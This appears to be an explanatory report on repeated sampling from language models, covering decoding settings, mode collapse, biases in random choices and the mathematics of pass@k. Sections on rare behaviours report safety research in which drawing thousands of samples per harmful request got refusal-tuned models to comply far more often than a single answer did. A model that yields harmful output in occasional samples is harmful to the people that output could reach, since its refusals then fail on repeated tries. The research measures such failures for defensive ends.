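# Repeated sampling from language models: the model's own biases or a search of the solution space?

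## How a language model produces an answer, and two readings of many answers

Repeated sampling means giving a language model the same prompt many times, in independent runs, and collecting the answers. Engineers do it to raise the odds that at least one answer is right. Researchers also do it to learn what a model tends to answer, and the answers can be surprisingly uniform. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, repeatedly gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the prompt "Name a random city in the world", with its default settings. The vast majority of the answers were "Valparaíso, Chile", whether or not the model had access to a user's earlier chats.

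Valparaíso is a correct answer, but so are thousands of other cities, and nothing in the prompt favours a Chilean port. GPT-5.5 can easily answer "Nairobi" when a question calls for it. It is less obvious whether the model would ever give that answer if the original prompt were repeated, or how many runs that would take. Both depend on how a model builds an answer.

### From tokens to a whole answer

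A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as common words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks. The model uses the prompt and any answer text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually contains tens of thousands of tokens or more. It then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A separate routine selects one token and appends it to the text. The process repeats on the longer text until the routine selects a special token that marks the end of the answer. When the routine selects tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, it is sampling, which is why the same prompt can produce different answers.

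The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed in the light of the tokens before it. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to y_d:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_d | x, y₁, …, y_{d−1})

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three tokens can open the answer to the city prompt: "Val" with probability 0.6, "Ky" (for Kyoto) with 0.3 and "Na" with 0.1. "Val" is followed by "paraíso" with probability 0.9, and otherwise by "encia". "Valparaíso" is followed by ", Chile" with probability 0.8, and otherwise the answer stops at the city's name. "Valparaíso, Chile" then has probability 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.432. If "Na" is followed by "irobi" half the time, and "Nairobi" by ", Kenya" with probability 0.8, then "Nairobi, Kenya" has probability 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04. A hundred runs would give "Valparaíso, Chile" about 43 times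 and "Nairobi, Kenya" about 4 times.

The model's output distribution is the full list of these probabilities for a fixed prompt and fixed settings. The model's default is the answer, or kind of answer, it gives most often when the prompt does not ask for a particular one.

A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. A 500-token essay in which every token had probability 0.9 would have a probability of about 1 in 10²³, so the exact text would practically never recur, even if every run made the same argument. Researchers therefore group texts that give the same answer (the same city, the same final number) and add up their probabilities.

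The grouping matters even more for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. For these models, the probability of "Valparaíso" is a sum over every possible stretch of reasoning that ends in that answer. OpenAI's developer guide describes the steps as reasoning tokens that users of its programming interface cannot see, and gives "medium" as GPT-5.5's default level of reasoning effort. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reproduces the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on a request for a random digit, which includes the line "I'll pick '7' this time". The visible answer is 7. Once the model had written that line, 7 would be almost certain, so any randomness came earlier in the reasoning.

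### Decoding settings

The rule that selects tokens is called decoding. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, so in principle it gives the same answer on every run. But it can miss the most probable whole answer, because a likely first token may be followed by many continuations that split its probability. Comparing all possible continuations is not feasible, so a common approximation, beam search, extends several probable partial answers in parallel.

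Temperature, written T, changes the token probabilities before sampling. If uᵢ is the model's score for token i, the token's probability becomes exp(uᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(uⱼ/T) over all tokens j. This is the same as raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. Lower values shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and higher values flatten the distribution. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

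Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, cuts off the improbable end. It keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the others and rescales. For the first token of the invented example, the settings work out as follows:

| Setting | "Val" | "Ky" | "Na" |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no cutoff | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| T = 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
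| T = 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| T = 1, top-p of 0.9 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With the top-p cutoff in place, no number of runs will ever produce Nairobi. Without it, a hundred runs would probably be enough.

Cutoffs exclude improbable tokens that can make the text incoherent. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019), which introduced top-p sampling, had OpenAI's early model GPT-2 continue a news story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Sampling from the full distribution eventually produced nonsense, because tens of thousands of very improbable tokens together hold enough probability that one of them is sooner or later chosen. Current models are far more fluent, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that raising the temperature still moves much of the probability to invalid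 continuations, so it is not a simple fix for the bias toward Valparaíso.

Users of many recent models cannot change these settings. Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet ignores temperature and top-p, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a company that relays requests to many developers' models. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page warns that parameter support differs between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. For outsiders, a commercial model's output distribution therefore usually means its distribution under settings chosen by the provider, which may not disclose them.

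### Base models and post-training

Training determines the next-token probabilities in stages. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the process for a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released with their training data and intermediate versions. The base models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, and finally on 50 or 100 billion tokens that prepared them for long documents. A base model continues text. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since both patterns occur in its training data.

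All later training is post-training, and it has three main forms:

- Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on prompts paired with suitable answers, so that the model responds as an assistant would.
- Preference tuning trains the model towards answers that people, or a model of their judgements, prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate model to imitate the judgements and then reward answers that it scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate model and works on pairs of better and worse answers.
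- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model attempt problems whose answers a program can check, and makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more probable.

Olmo 3 Think, the variant that reasons at length, went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR in that order. The Olmo team also made a variant, RL-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Other developers arrange the stages differently. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the sequence for another open model, Apertus 1.5 8B, as supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage.

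Each of these stages changes the next-token probabilities, and through them the output distribution. When developers publish a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each stage, researchers can give each copy the same prompt and see when a default appeared or grew stronger. Outsiders can't make this comparison for a closed model such as GPT-5.5 because they don't have the checkpoints.

### Two readings of many answers

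On one reading, a thousand answers from one model all reflect the same bias, which here means a systematic tendency to produce some answers more often than others that are equally good. Each new sample comes from the same output distribution, so drawing more samples gives a more precise estimate of the bias but does not remove it.

Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, had two models predict the votes of real respondents to a US election survey from short profiles. They queried the models several times per voter and took the majority answer, which evens out random differences between runs. The predicted vote shares of some demographic groups were still off by 10 percentage points or more. Repeated queries did not reduce such errors because, as they write, "a mistake repeated in every run survives the majority vote".

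Majority voting can make answers less accurate. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that repeated samples under a fixed prompt and fixed settings are independent draws from one distribution, so the classical mathematics of jury votes applies to them exactly. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, taking more samples makes the majority more likely to be right. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority has about a 25% chance of being right with 11 samples and about a 2% chance with 101.

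The other reading treats sampling as a search. On this view, the default is only the most frequent of many things a model can produce, and drawing more samples to find an unlikely but good answer is worthwhile if something can pick it out. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested repeated sampling in *Large Language Monkeys*, named after the monkeys who would eventually type out Shakespeare by hitting keys at random. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct (also called pass@k, for k samples). Coverage kept rising as they drew more samples.

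One of their experiments supports both readings. They drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model of the time, on a set of mathematics problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They also tried choosing a single final answer without knowing the correct one, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers. The largest improvement in accuracy from these methods over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Nearly every problem had correct answers among its samples, but for many problems they were heavily outnumbered by wrong ones. Coverage somewhat overstates the model's ability here, because a sample counted as correct if its final answer matched, and some of 10,000 attempts will match by luck. Even so, the same samples can lead to opposite conclusions depending on whether one counts votes or checks each answer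 against the key.

The invented city numbers show why. Suppose the prompt were a factual question, with "Nairobi, Kenya" (4%) as the right answer and "Valparaíso, Chile" (43%) as a wrong one. A vote over a hundred runs would return Valparaíso practically every time. With the same model, a person able to recognise the right answer would find it in 98% of batches of a hundred runs, and in about a third of batches of ten.

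Both readings describe draws from the same distribution, so they are compatible accounts of what a model does. Which one fits a given task depends on, among other things, how the distribution spreads probability over good and bad answers and how many samples are drawn. An answer with probability q takes 1/q samples on average to appear for the first time, which is 25 samples at 4% and a billion at one in a billion. Brown and colleagues note that a model which gives every sequence some probability would reach full coverage with unlimited samples, but that this matters in practice only when a feasible number is enough. From here on, "reachable" therefore means likely to appear within a stated number of samples.

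Finally, it matters whether a verifier, meaning a program, test or judge, can recognise a good answer. Proof checkers and software tests are dependable verifiers, and with one of them a single success among thousands of failures is enough. A verifier doesn't help with the city prompt, since every real city passes. Only the spread of the answers matters there, and the search reading is of little use.

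### Three questions about one model

A modest number of runs will often reveal a model's default, meaning the answer it usually gives. In *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, Żatuchin (2026) asked six commercial systems, 200 times each, for six random numbers from 1 to 49. There are nearly 14 million possible tickets, so if the draws were fair, only about one in 700 such sets of 200 would contain a repeat. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna gave only 8 different tickets in 200 answers, and half of the answers were the same ticket. Żatuchin, who heads a company that sells measurements of AI answers, did not rule out that some providers were returning stored responses, which would exaggerate the effect.

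**What does a model answer if asked often enough?** The prompt stays the same and the number of runs increases. The most likely answer can be a poor guide to what these runs will produce, because two models that share it may give other answers very different probabilities. One model may give dozens of alternatives a probability of 1% each, while the other gives each of them one in a million. Two hundred runs would uncover many of the first model's alternatives and probably none of the second's.

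**What can it answer if asked differently?** Changing the prompt changes the output distribution, so an answer that was rare under the old prompt may become nearly certain under the new one. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, tested this with logic puzzles for which they knew every valid solution. In puzzles with six solutions, a model's least frequent solution made up only 4 to 10% of its answers when the prompt allowed any of the six. Hou and Tang then added facts to the prompt that left only one chosen solution correct. The models produced that solution 95 to 100% of the time, however rare it had been, so they could evidently still produce the solutions they seldom gave. The added facts also make a puzzle easier, as Hou and Tang acknowledge, so this result does not show how many runs of the original prompt it would take to get the same solution.

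A different prompt doesn't always widen the range of answers either. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100 gave 42 in 78% of 200 runs. When told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of runs. In Żatuchin's test, the most common set made up 8% of the model grok-4.5's answers when the prompt simply asked for six different random numbers. When the prompt called them lottery numbers, the most common set made up 72%.

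## What a model's default is and how samples measure it

A model's "default" could mean the single text it is most likely to produce, the kind of answer it gives most often, or its behaviour under a neutral prompt. These can differ greatly, and it is easy to measure one but draw conclusions about another.

### The most probable text and the most common answer

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, because heads is more likely on each flip. But that sequence has a probability of about 6.5 in 10²³, so it will almost never occur. There is about a 97% chance that 100 flips will produce between 50 and 70 heads.

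Long answers from a language model are similar. At many points, the next word could be an obvious one or any of several less obvious ones. The most probable text may use the obvious word nearly every time, but sampled texts hardly ever use it that consistently. This helps explain why beam search, which looks for probable texts, made GPT-2 so repetitive.

The two can also come apart in short answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user asks whether to learn the piano or the guitar:

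| Kind of answer | Share of runs | Most probable single wording |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends the piano | 55% | 0.1% |
| Recommends the guitar | 39% | 0.1% |
| "It depends on what you enjoy." | 6% | 6% |

The most probable text is "It depends on what you enjoy", although 94% of runs recommend an instrument. The most common kind of answer recommends the piano. Greedy decoding could return the "It depends" text, a piano recommendation, or a recommendation of another instrument, depending on which opening word is most probable.

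The share of runs that give an answer is the useful measure of what a model tends to answer, and this report uses "default" in that sense throughout. The share depends on how the researcher groups the answers. Someone who only wanted to know whether the model commits to an answer would count the first two rows together and report a default of 94%.

### Prompt, template and settings

Defining a default by a neutral prompt is difficult because no prompt is entirely neutral. Chat software wraps a user's question in a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that show where each turn begins and who is speaking. Developers often add a system message before the question, with instructions about the assistant's role or tone. The model processes the template and system message as tokens, just like the question.

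In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) measured how much the template matters by giving the same instruction-tuned model the request "Please generate a random news" 1,024 times with the usual template and 1,024 times without it. The headlines covered sport, health, politics and other subjects without the template, but were overwhelmingly about science with it.

They then compared five tuned models on nine tasks, including story completion and travel recommendations. The bare request gave more varied answers than the templated one in 41 of the 45 comparisons. Replacing the template's markers with meaningless ones restored only a little of the variety, and answers were less varied even with plain-text labels for the user and the assistant than with no labels. Raising the temperature increased variety much less when the template was present.

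Some of the extra variety probably came from worse answers. On 805 general questions, a model trained to score answers gave higher scores to the best templated answers than to the best untemplated ones. But when Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a model on instructions without a template, its answers scored better than the templated ones and were about as varied as those to the bare request. This suggests that good answers don't need the template's markers, and that models learn during tuning to associate the markers with a narrow range of responses.

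Small changes to the question, such as reordering the options, also affect which answer a model favours. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, a model asked to choose evenly from "left, right, up, down, fire" favoured "up". When the list began with "up, down", the model mostly chose "left" and "right". The favoured words came third in the first list, and third and fourth in the second, so the model seems to have favoured positions more than words.

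A model's default therefore depends on the prompt, system message, template and decoding settings. "GPT-5.5 answers Valparaíso" is a finding about one prompt under OpenAI's default settings. A claim about the model in general needs evidence from many prompts and should cover only what holds across them.

### Many speakers or one character

One influential view is that a base model has no character of its own. The pseudonymous researcher janus, then at the AI company Conjecture, set it out in online posts including *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022). A base model has learned to continue text by a vast number of writers. If the prompt is "Are bugs real?", the writer could be a biologist, a child or a philosopher, and each run fills in such unstated facts differently. janus calls such a model a simulator and describes the prompt as "a window into possible worlds". On this view, a base model's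 most frequent answer is just the answer that the most plausible writers would share.

janus contrasted GPT-3's base model, davinci, with a tuned version called text-davinci-002. The tuned model answered "Are bugs real?" in nearly the same way on every run, with the statement that there is no one answer. When janus changed the middle of the answer and let the model continue, it often returned to the same closing sentence. Asked for a random integer from 0 to 100, the base model spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while the tuned model strongly favoured 97. janus wrote that the tuned model's behaviour looked more like that of a coherent goal-directed agent than a simulator, but did not claim to know what this meant.

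The post originally attributed mode collapse to RLHF, but janus later added a correction because text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF. According to a follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, OpenAI had fine-tuned it on highly rated samples, and its outputs were more concentrated than those of the RLHF model. The observations of text-davinci-002 still hold, but they are not evidence about RLHF.

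Tuned models plausibly have stable dispositions, because developers train them to respond as one assistant, and an assistant should usually give the same advice to everyone who asks the same question. If a model's information makes a claim 80% likely, the helpful reply is "probably" on every run, not "yes" on 80% of runs and "no" on the rest. Identical answers may therefore reflect a stable disposition and are not necessarily a fault.

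But consistency across prompts is a stronger property than consistency across runs of one prompt, and janus found much less of it. The number text-davinci-002 gave most often was usually 97, 33 or 42, depending on the prompt, and its share ranged from about 10% to 70%. When the prompt imitated a Python session, the numbers were spread relatively evenly. These were informal tests on a few models from 2022, so they can't establish how current models behave.

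Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2024) found in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* that the prompt could also abruptly change the behaviour of tuned GPT-3.5 models. They asked for random coin flips and supplied the start of the sequence, which repeated a simple pattern. When the start was short, the models continued with irregular flips, but once the pattern had repeated often enough, they switched to copying it. Bigelow and colleagues interpret this as the model settling on one explanation of where the flips come from. This resembles janus's account of a base model, in which a longer prompt leaves fewer possible writers.

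### Random numbers and coin flips

For most prompts, nobody knows the right distribution of answers. Requests for random numbers are an exception because the prompt specifies the target distribution. Researchers often measure the error as the total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn the model's distribution into the target. It is 0 when the two match exactly and 1 when they don't overlap.

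In *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023) ran an early test that asked Meta's LLaMA models for two-digit decimals spread evenly between 0 and 1. Nearly all outputs were valid, but the models strongly favoured some values. Larger models came closer to an even spread, as did models given more example numbers in the prompt. An instruction-tuned version did worse.

Newer and larger models still have this problem. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* describes tests with 1,024 independent draws each from models including Gemini 3.0 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The models' counts were so uneven that a fair source would almost never produce them. Changing the temperature and cutoffs didn't help enough, and temperatures far above the normal range mainly produced invalid answers. With its reasoning switched off, Qwen3 gave 42 every time it was asked to choose a number from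 1 to 100. The strongest models had no good source of randomness, but they could correctly convert a random number supplied in the prompt into a draw from the requested distribution.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* shows the same gap in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model answered heads in 85% of 200 runs when asked for a fair coin flip. It always answered A when asked to choose A with probability 70% and B with 30%, and always answered B when the percentages were swapped. But it correctly gave 70% and 30% when asked to describe the distribution in a single reply.

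Raising the temperature can't fix this. On some of these tasks, the top two tokens' scores differed by about 14. For a 70/30 split, that difference divided by the temperature must equal ln(70/30), or about 0.85, so the temperature would have to be about 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

The most frequent answer can therefore follow the instructions even when the answer frequencies do not. GPT-4o always answered "A", which was the likelier option, but it would be badly wrong to read that 100% as the model's estimate of A's probability. This matters for researchers who use models in place of survey respondents. On 100 opinion questions, the answers GPT-4o gave as many simulated people had an average distance of 0.46 from real survey results. Asking the model directly for the distribution of opinion reduced the distance to 0.22.

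### Samples that lean towards an ideal

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* that when a prompt does not state a target, samples are a compromise between what is typical in the world and what is ideal. They asked models for the average value of something, its ideal value, and the first number that came to mind. For daily television viewing, for example, GPT-4 at temperature zero gave an average of 3.5 hours, an ideal of 2 and a sample of 2.5.

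An early version of the work, *Exploring Value Biases* (2024), reported that GPT-4's samples lay on the ideal side of the average for 24 of 36 such quantities. This is weak evidence because many of the samples were close to 3 whatever the question, including 3.7 for calories eaten in a day and 3.2 for hours of sleep. Since most of the ideals were lower than the averages, a program that always answered 3 would have landed on the ideal side for 26 of the 36.

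Their experiment with an invented hobby, "glubbing", is more convincing. The prompt listed 100 people's weekly hours of glubbing, with an average of about 45, and gave each person a grade. In one version more hours earned better grades, and in another fewer hours did. GPT-4 reported the average accurately in both cases. When asked for the first number that came to mind, its answer shifted towards whichever end had the better grades, so a fixed bias towards one number can't explain the shift.

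The final study covered 500 concepts and 15 models, according to the team's summary page, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025). The pull towards the ideal grew with model size and with instruction tuning or RLHF. In one test, GPT-4 acted as a doctor and estimated patients' recovery times. Its estimates were shorter than its own stated average more often than chance would explain. If this holds generally, a default is partly a recommendation, even when the user only wanted an example. The summary page also reports that the models' ideals often differed from people's.

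### When the model can see its earlier answers

In ordinary repeated sampling, no run has access to the others, so having already answered 7 many times can't affect a model's next answer. Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, tested whether access to earlier answers would change later ones. They asked eight models the same question 30 times in separate conversations, then 30 times within one conversation. The 36 questions covered nine topics, each with a request for an opinion, a request for a random choice, an easy factual question and a hard one. They randomized the order of the options, so a preference for one position could not explain the results.

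GPT-4o chose 7 as its random digit about 70% of the time in separate conversations. Within one conversation, it chose each digit about 10% of the time. The B-score of an answer is the difference between these two shares, here about 0.6. For GPT-4o, the average share of the most common answer changed as follows:

| Type of question | Separate conversations | One conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among four options | 77% | 29% |
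| Opinion | 89% | 68% |
| Hard factual question | 68% | 39% |

For easy questions the share stayed almost unchanged, as it should when one answer is correct. When asked to vote in the 2024 US presidential election, GPT-4o picked Biden over Trump even after many repetitions. When asked to choose randomly between the two, it favoured Biden at first but later picked each roughly equally often. Vo and colleagues interpret answers that persist as genuine preferences and answers that fade as artefacts of asking only once.

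This is some of the better evidence for stable dispositions in tuned models, but the data don't fully support the interpretation. A conversation that already contains ten answers is a different prompt, with its own output distribution. Repeating "Biden" could reflect a preference or models' tendency to stay consistent with text already in the conversation. A stricter test would put the opposite answer in the earlier turns and see whether the model returned to its usual answer.

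An even count also doesn't mean that the model has started to draw at random. In a similar test in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to choose random digits with all its earlier choices in the prompt. The totals were nearly even, but the model kept them even by avoiding recent answers. Only 14 of 1,023 digits repeated the one just before, whereas fair draws would give about 102 repeats.

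### What samples can show about rare answers

A few hundred runs are enough to estimate how often a model gives a common answer. If the answer appears in 78% of 200 runs, its true rate is probably within about 6 percentage points of that. Rare answers are much harder to measure, because they may not appear at all.

If an answer has probability p, the chance that none of n independent runs produces it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if n runs never produce the answer, the usual 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n. A thousand runs without the answer rule out rates much above 0.3%, but a service that handles a million requests a day could still produce it 3,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million runs without the answer.

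The rule assumes that the test runs are independent and resemble actual use. It also hides differences between prompts. Suppose one prompt in 2,000 triggers some behaviour every time and the others never do. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts would miss it about 61% of the time.

Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, addressed this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) by estimating how likely each test prompt was to produce an unwanted behaviour, even if it never did so in testing. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of prompts grew, so they extrapolated the trend to larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to help decide whether a risk needs attention,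 but it is not precise. The forecasts also depend heavily on a few high-risk test prompts and assume that real users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can look much safer when judged on one answer per request than on many. The researchers gave 313 harmful requests to five open models that developers had tuned to refuse such requests. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

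A model judged which answers were harmful, and at this scale even a very accurate judge could distort the result. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one false alarm. But Olmo's low figure suggests the judge made such errors much less often, unless it was less accurate on Llama's answers than on Olmo's.

Researchers are looking for ways to study rare behaviours that take less computation than drawing millions of samples. The results still depend on the setting. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), estimated rates of one behaviour varied substantially between models and between sets of prompts. Collecting realistic examples is also difficult. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for finding rare outputs that match a given text pattern. None of them was efficient while also finding examples in the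 same proportions as they occur in the model's own output.

An output that a model produces once in a million runs is usually better described as a possibility than as a tendency, since nearly every text has some probability and the model does something else in the other 999,999 runs. The distinction hardly matters to the operator of a large service, because a million requests a day would produce about one such output daily.

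The rate under one prompt may be a poor guide to the rate under another. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewordings, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If an output has a one-in-a-million chance under one wording, it makes sense to speak of a tendency only if the chance is much higher under other natural wordings, such as one in a thousand under several of them, and then only in those situations.

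An output can also be rare even though the model is fully able to produce it. The model may be very unlikely to choose a certain opening but continue fluently once it has. So a narrow default does not by itself show lost steerability, meaning that the model has become worse at adopting another view or manner on request. Cueing experiments, such as Hou and Tang's logic puzzles with added facts, can reveal abilities that the model rarely shows by default.

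## What independent samples can reach: the mathematics

If a model gives some answer with probability p, k independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one of them produces it is therefore:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For a problem with several correct answers, p is their total probability. The formula also applies to any answer or group of answers, correct or not.

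| Runs | p = 0.001 | p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | nearly 100% | 95% |

If each run has a small probability p of giving a particular answer, it takes about 3/p runs to have a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once, so an answer a thousand times rarer takes about a thousand times as many runs.

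More runs do not change the model's bias. Someone who keeps one copy of each distinct answer can ignore the unequal frequencies, but an answer with probability p still takes an average of 1/p runs to appear.

The formula assumes that runs are independent and that p stays the same. Both are true by design when every run starts from the same prompt with fresh random draws. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, checked this on five batches of answers from a small Llama model. The model's success rate on a given problem varied between batches little more than chance would explain. The assumptions fail if a provider returns stored responses or if a system shows the model its earlier attempts.

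### How many different answers to expect

If a single run gives answer i with probability pᵢ, then answer i appears at least once in k independent runs with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. The expected number of distinct answers is the sum of these probabilities over all possible answers, because each answer adds one to the count if it appears at all.

Suppose a model has a default answer and 50 alternatives. If each alternative has a probability of 1%, a hundred runs produce about 33 distinct answers on average. If each has a probability of one in a million, it takes a million runs to produce as many.

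Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. A classical method, the Good–Turing estimate, takes the chance that the next run gives a new answer to be the share of runs whose answers have appeared exactly once. If 60 of 1,000 runs gave such answers, that chance is about 6%. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) discusses bounds on the error of this estimate. For 1,000 runs, the error is typically no more than about 3 percentage points. But the estimate can't show whether the 6% is spread across a hundred unseen answers or a hundred million.

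*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) extends the method to predict how many new items a language model would produce in further queries. Its experiments used 100,000 queries to make predictions for 100 times as many. Assuming more queries can only raise the estimated total, so any estimate of everything a model knows depends on the number assumed.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) points out that counting distinct correct answers also mixes up variety with accuracy. For example, a problem might have ten correct answers. Model A is right in only 10% of runs, but its correct runs are spread evenly over all ten answers. Model B is always right, but it gives the same answer in 90% of runs and divides the rest evenly among the other nine.

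| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct correct answers in 20 runs, on average | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Chance that two correct answers differ | 90% | 19% |
| Effective number of correct answers | 10 | 1.2 |

Model B finds more distinct answers only because all its runs are correct. This is why d'Aliberti and colleagues recommend the measure in the second row. If qᵢ is the share of correct runs that give answer i, the chance that two correct runs give different answers is 1 − Σqᵢ². The effective number of answers, 1/Σqᵢ², is the number of equally common answers that would give the same chance.

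### Estimating pass@k

Researchers don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of samples. If c of n samples are correct, the obvious method is to put c/n into the formula in place of p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this gives too low a result on average. They used a different estimator:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

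Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that are all wrong. The estimate is therefore the share of k-sample subsets that contain at least one correct answer. Each subset is a set of k independent runs, so the estimate is right on average.

Suppose 2 of 200 samples are correct and k is 100. A random subset of 100 misses both correct samples with probability (100/200) × (99/199), or about 25%, so the estimated chance of getting at least one correct sample is about 75%. The obvious method uses the observed success rate of 1% and gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

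An estimate that is right on average can still be far off for a single problem. If none of 200 samples is correct, the estimate of pass@k is zero for every k up to 200. But the true p could plausibly be as high as 1.5%, which would make pass@100 about 78%. Averaging over many problems evens out much of this error.

Chen and colleagues used the estimator to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on 164 programming problems. They found that the best temperature depends on k. For one smaller version of Codex, it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. A higher temperature can make a typical attempt worse while making unusual correct programs more likely, which matters more when there are many attempts.

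### Why average coverage improves slowly

Benchmarks usually report pass@k as an average over many problems. Putting the average p into the formula can greatly overestimate coverage. Take two problems, one with p = 0.2 and the other with p = 0.0002. The average p is about 0.1, which would give almost full coverage after 100 runs. But the model would almost certainly solve the first problem and have only a 2% chance of solving the second, so expected coverage is 51%.

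On any one problem, the chance that every run has failed falls exponentially, because each additional run multiplies it by 1 − p, where p is the chance that a single run succeeds. But Brown and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of average coverage often follows a power law, roughly a·k⁻ᵇ for k runs and constants a and b. When coverage is high, this quantity is close to the share of problems still unsolved. Each tenfold increase in runs then cuts that share by about the same factor, while adding a fixed number of runs cuts it by a smaller factor each time.

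Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how exponential progress on each problem can produce a power law overall. A simple case is a benchmark whose problems have values of p spread evenly between 0 and 1. The unsolved share after k runs is the average of (1 − p)ᵏ over that range, which is 1/(k + 1), or about 9% after 10 runs, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. The early runs solve most of the easy problems, so further progress depends on harder ones.

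More generally, after k runs the model has probably solved most problems with p well above 1/k and few of those with p well below it. The unsolved share therefore depends on how many problems have p below roughly 1/k. If the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the share below 1/k follows a power law, proportional to k⁻ᵇ. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that such a density produces the power law and, under mild conditions, that the power law requires it.

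Real data fit this explanation. In repeated attempts to solve 128 mathematics problems and to get models to comply with 159 harmful requests, failure rates fell exponentially on the individual problems and requests, while most averages followed power laws. One exception was Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose average failure rate on the harmful requests fell faster than any power law. Every request had succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of very hard cases to slow the decline.

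With exponent b, halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/b) times as many runs, which is 4 times as many for b = 0.5 and 16 times as many for b = 0.25.

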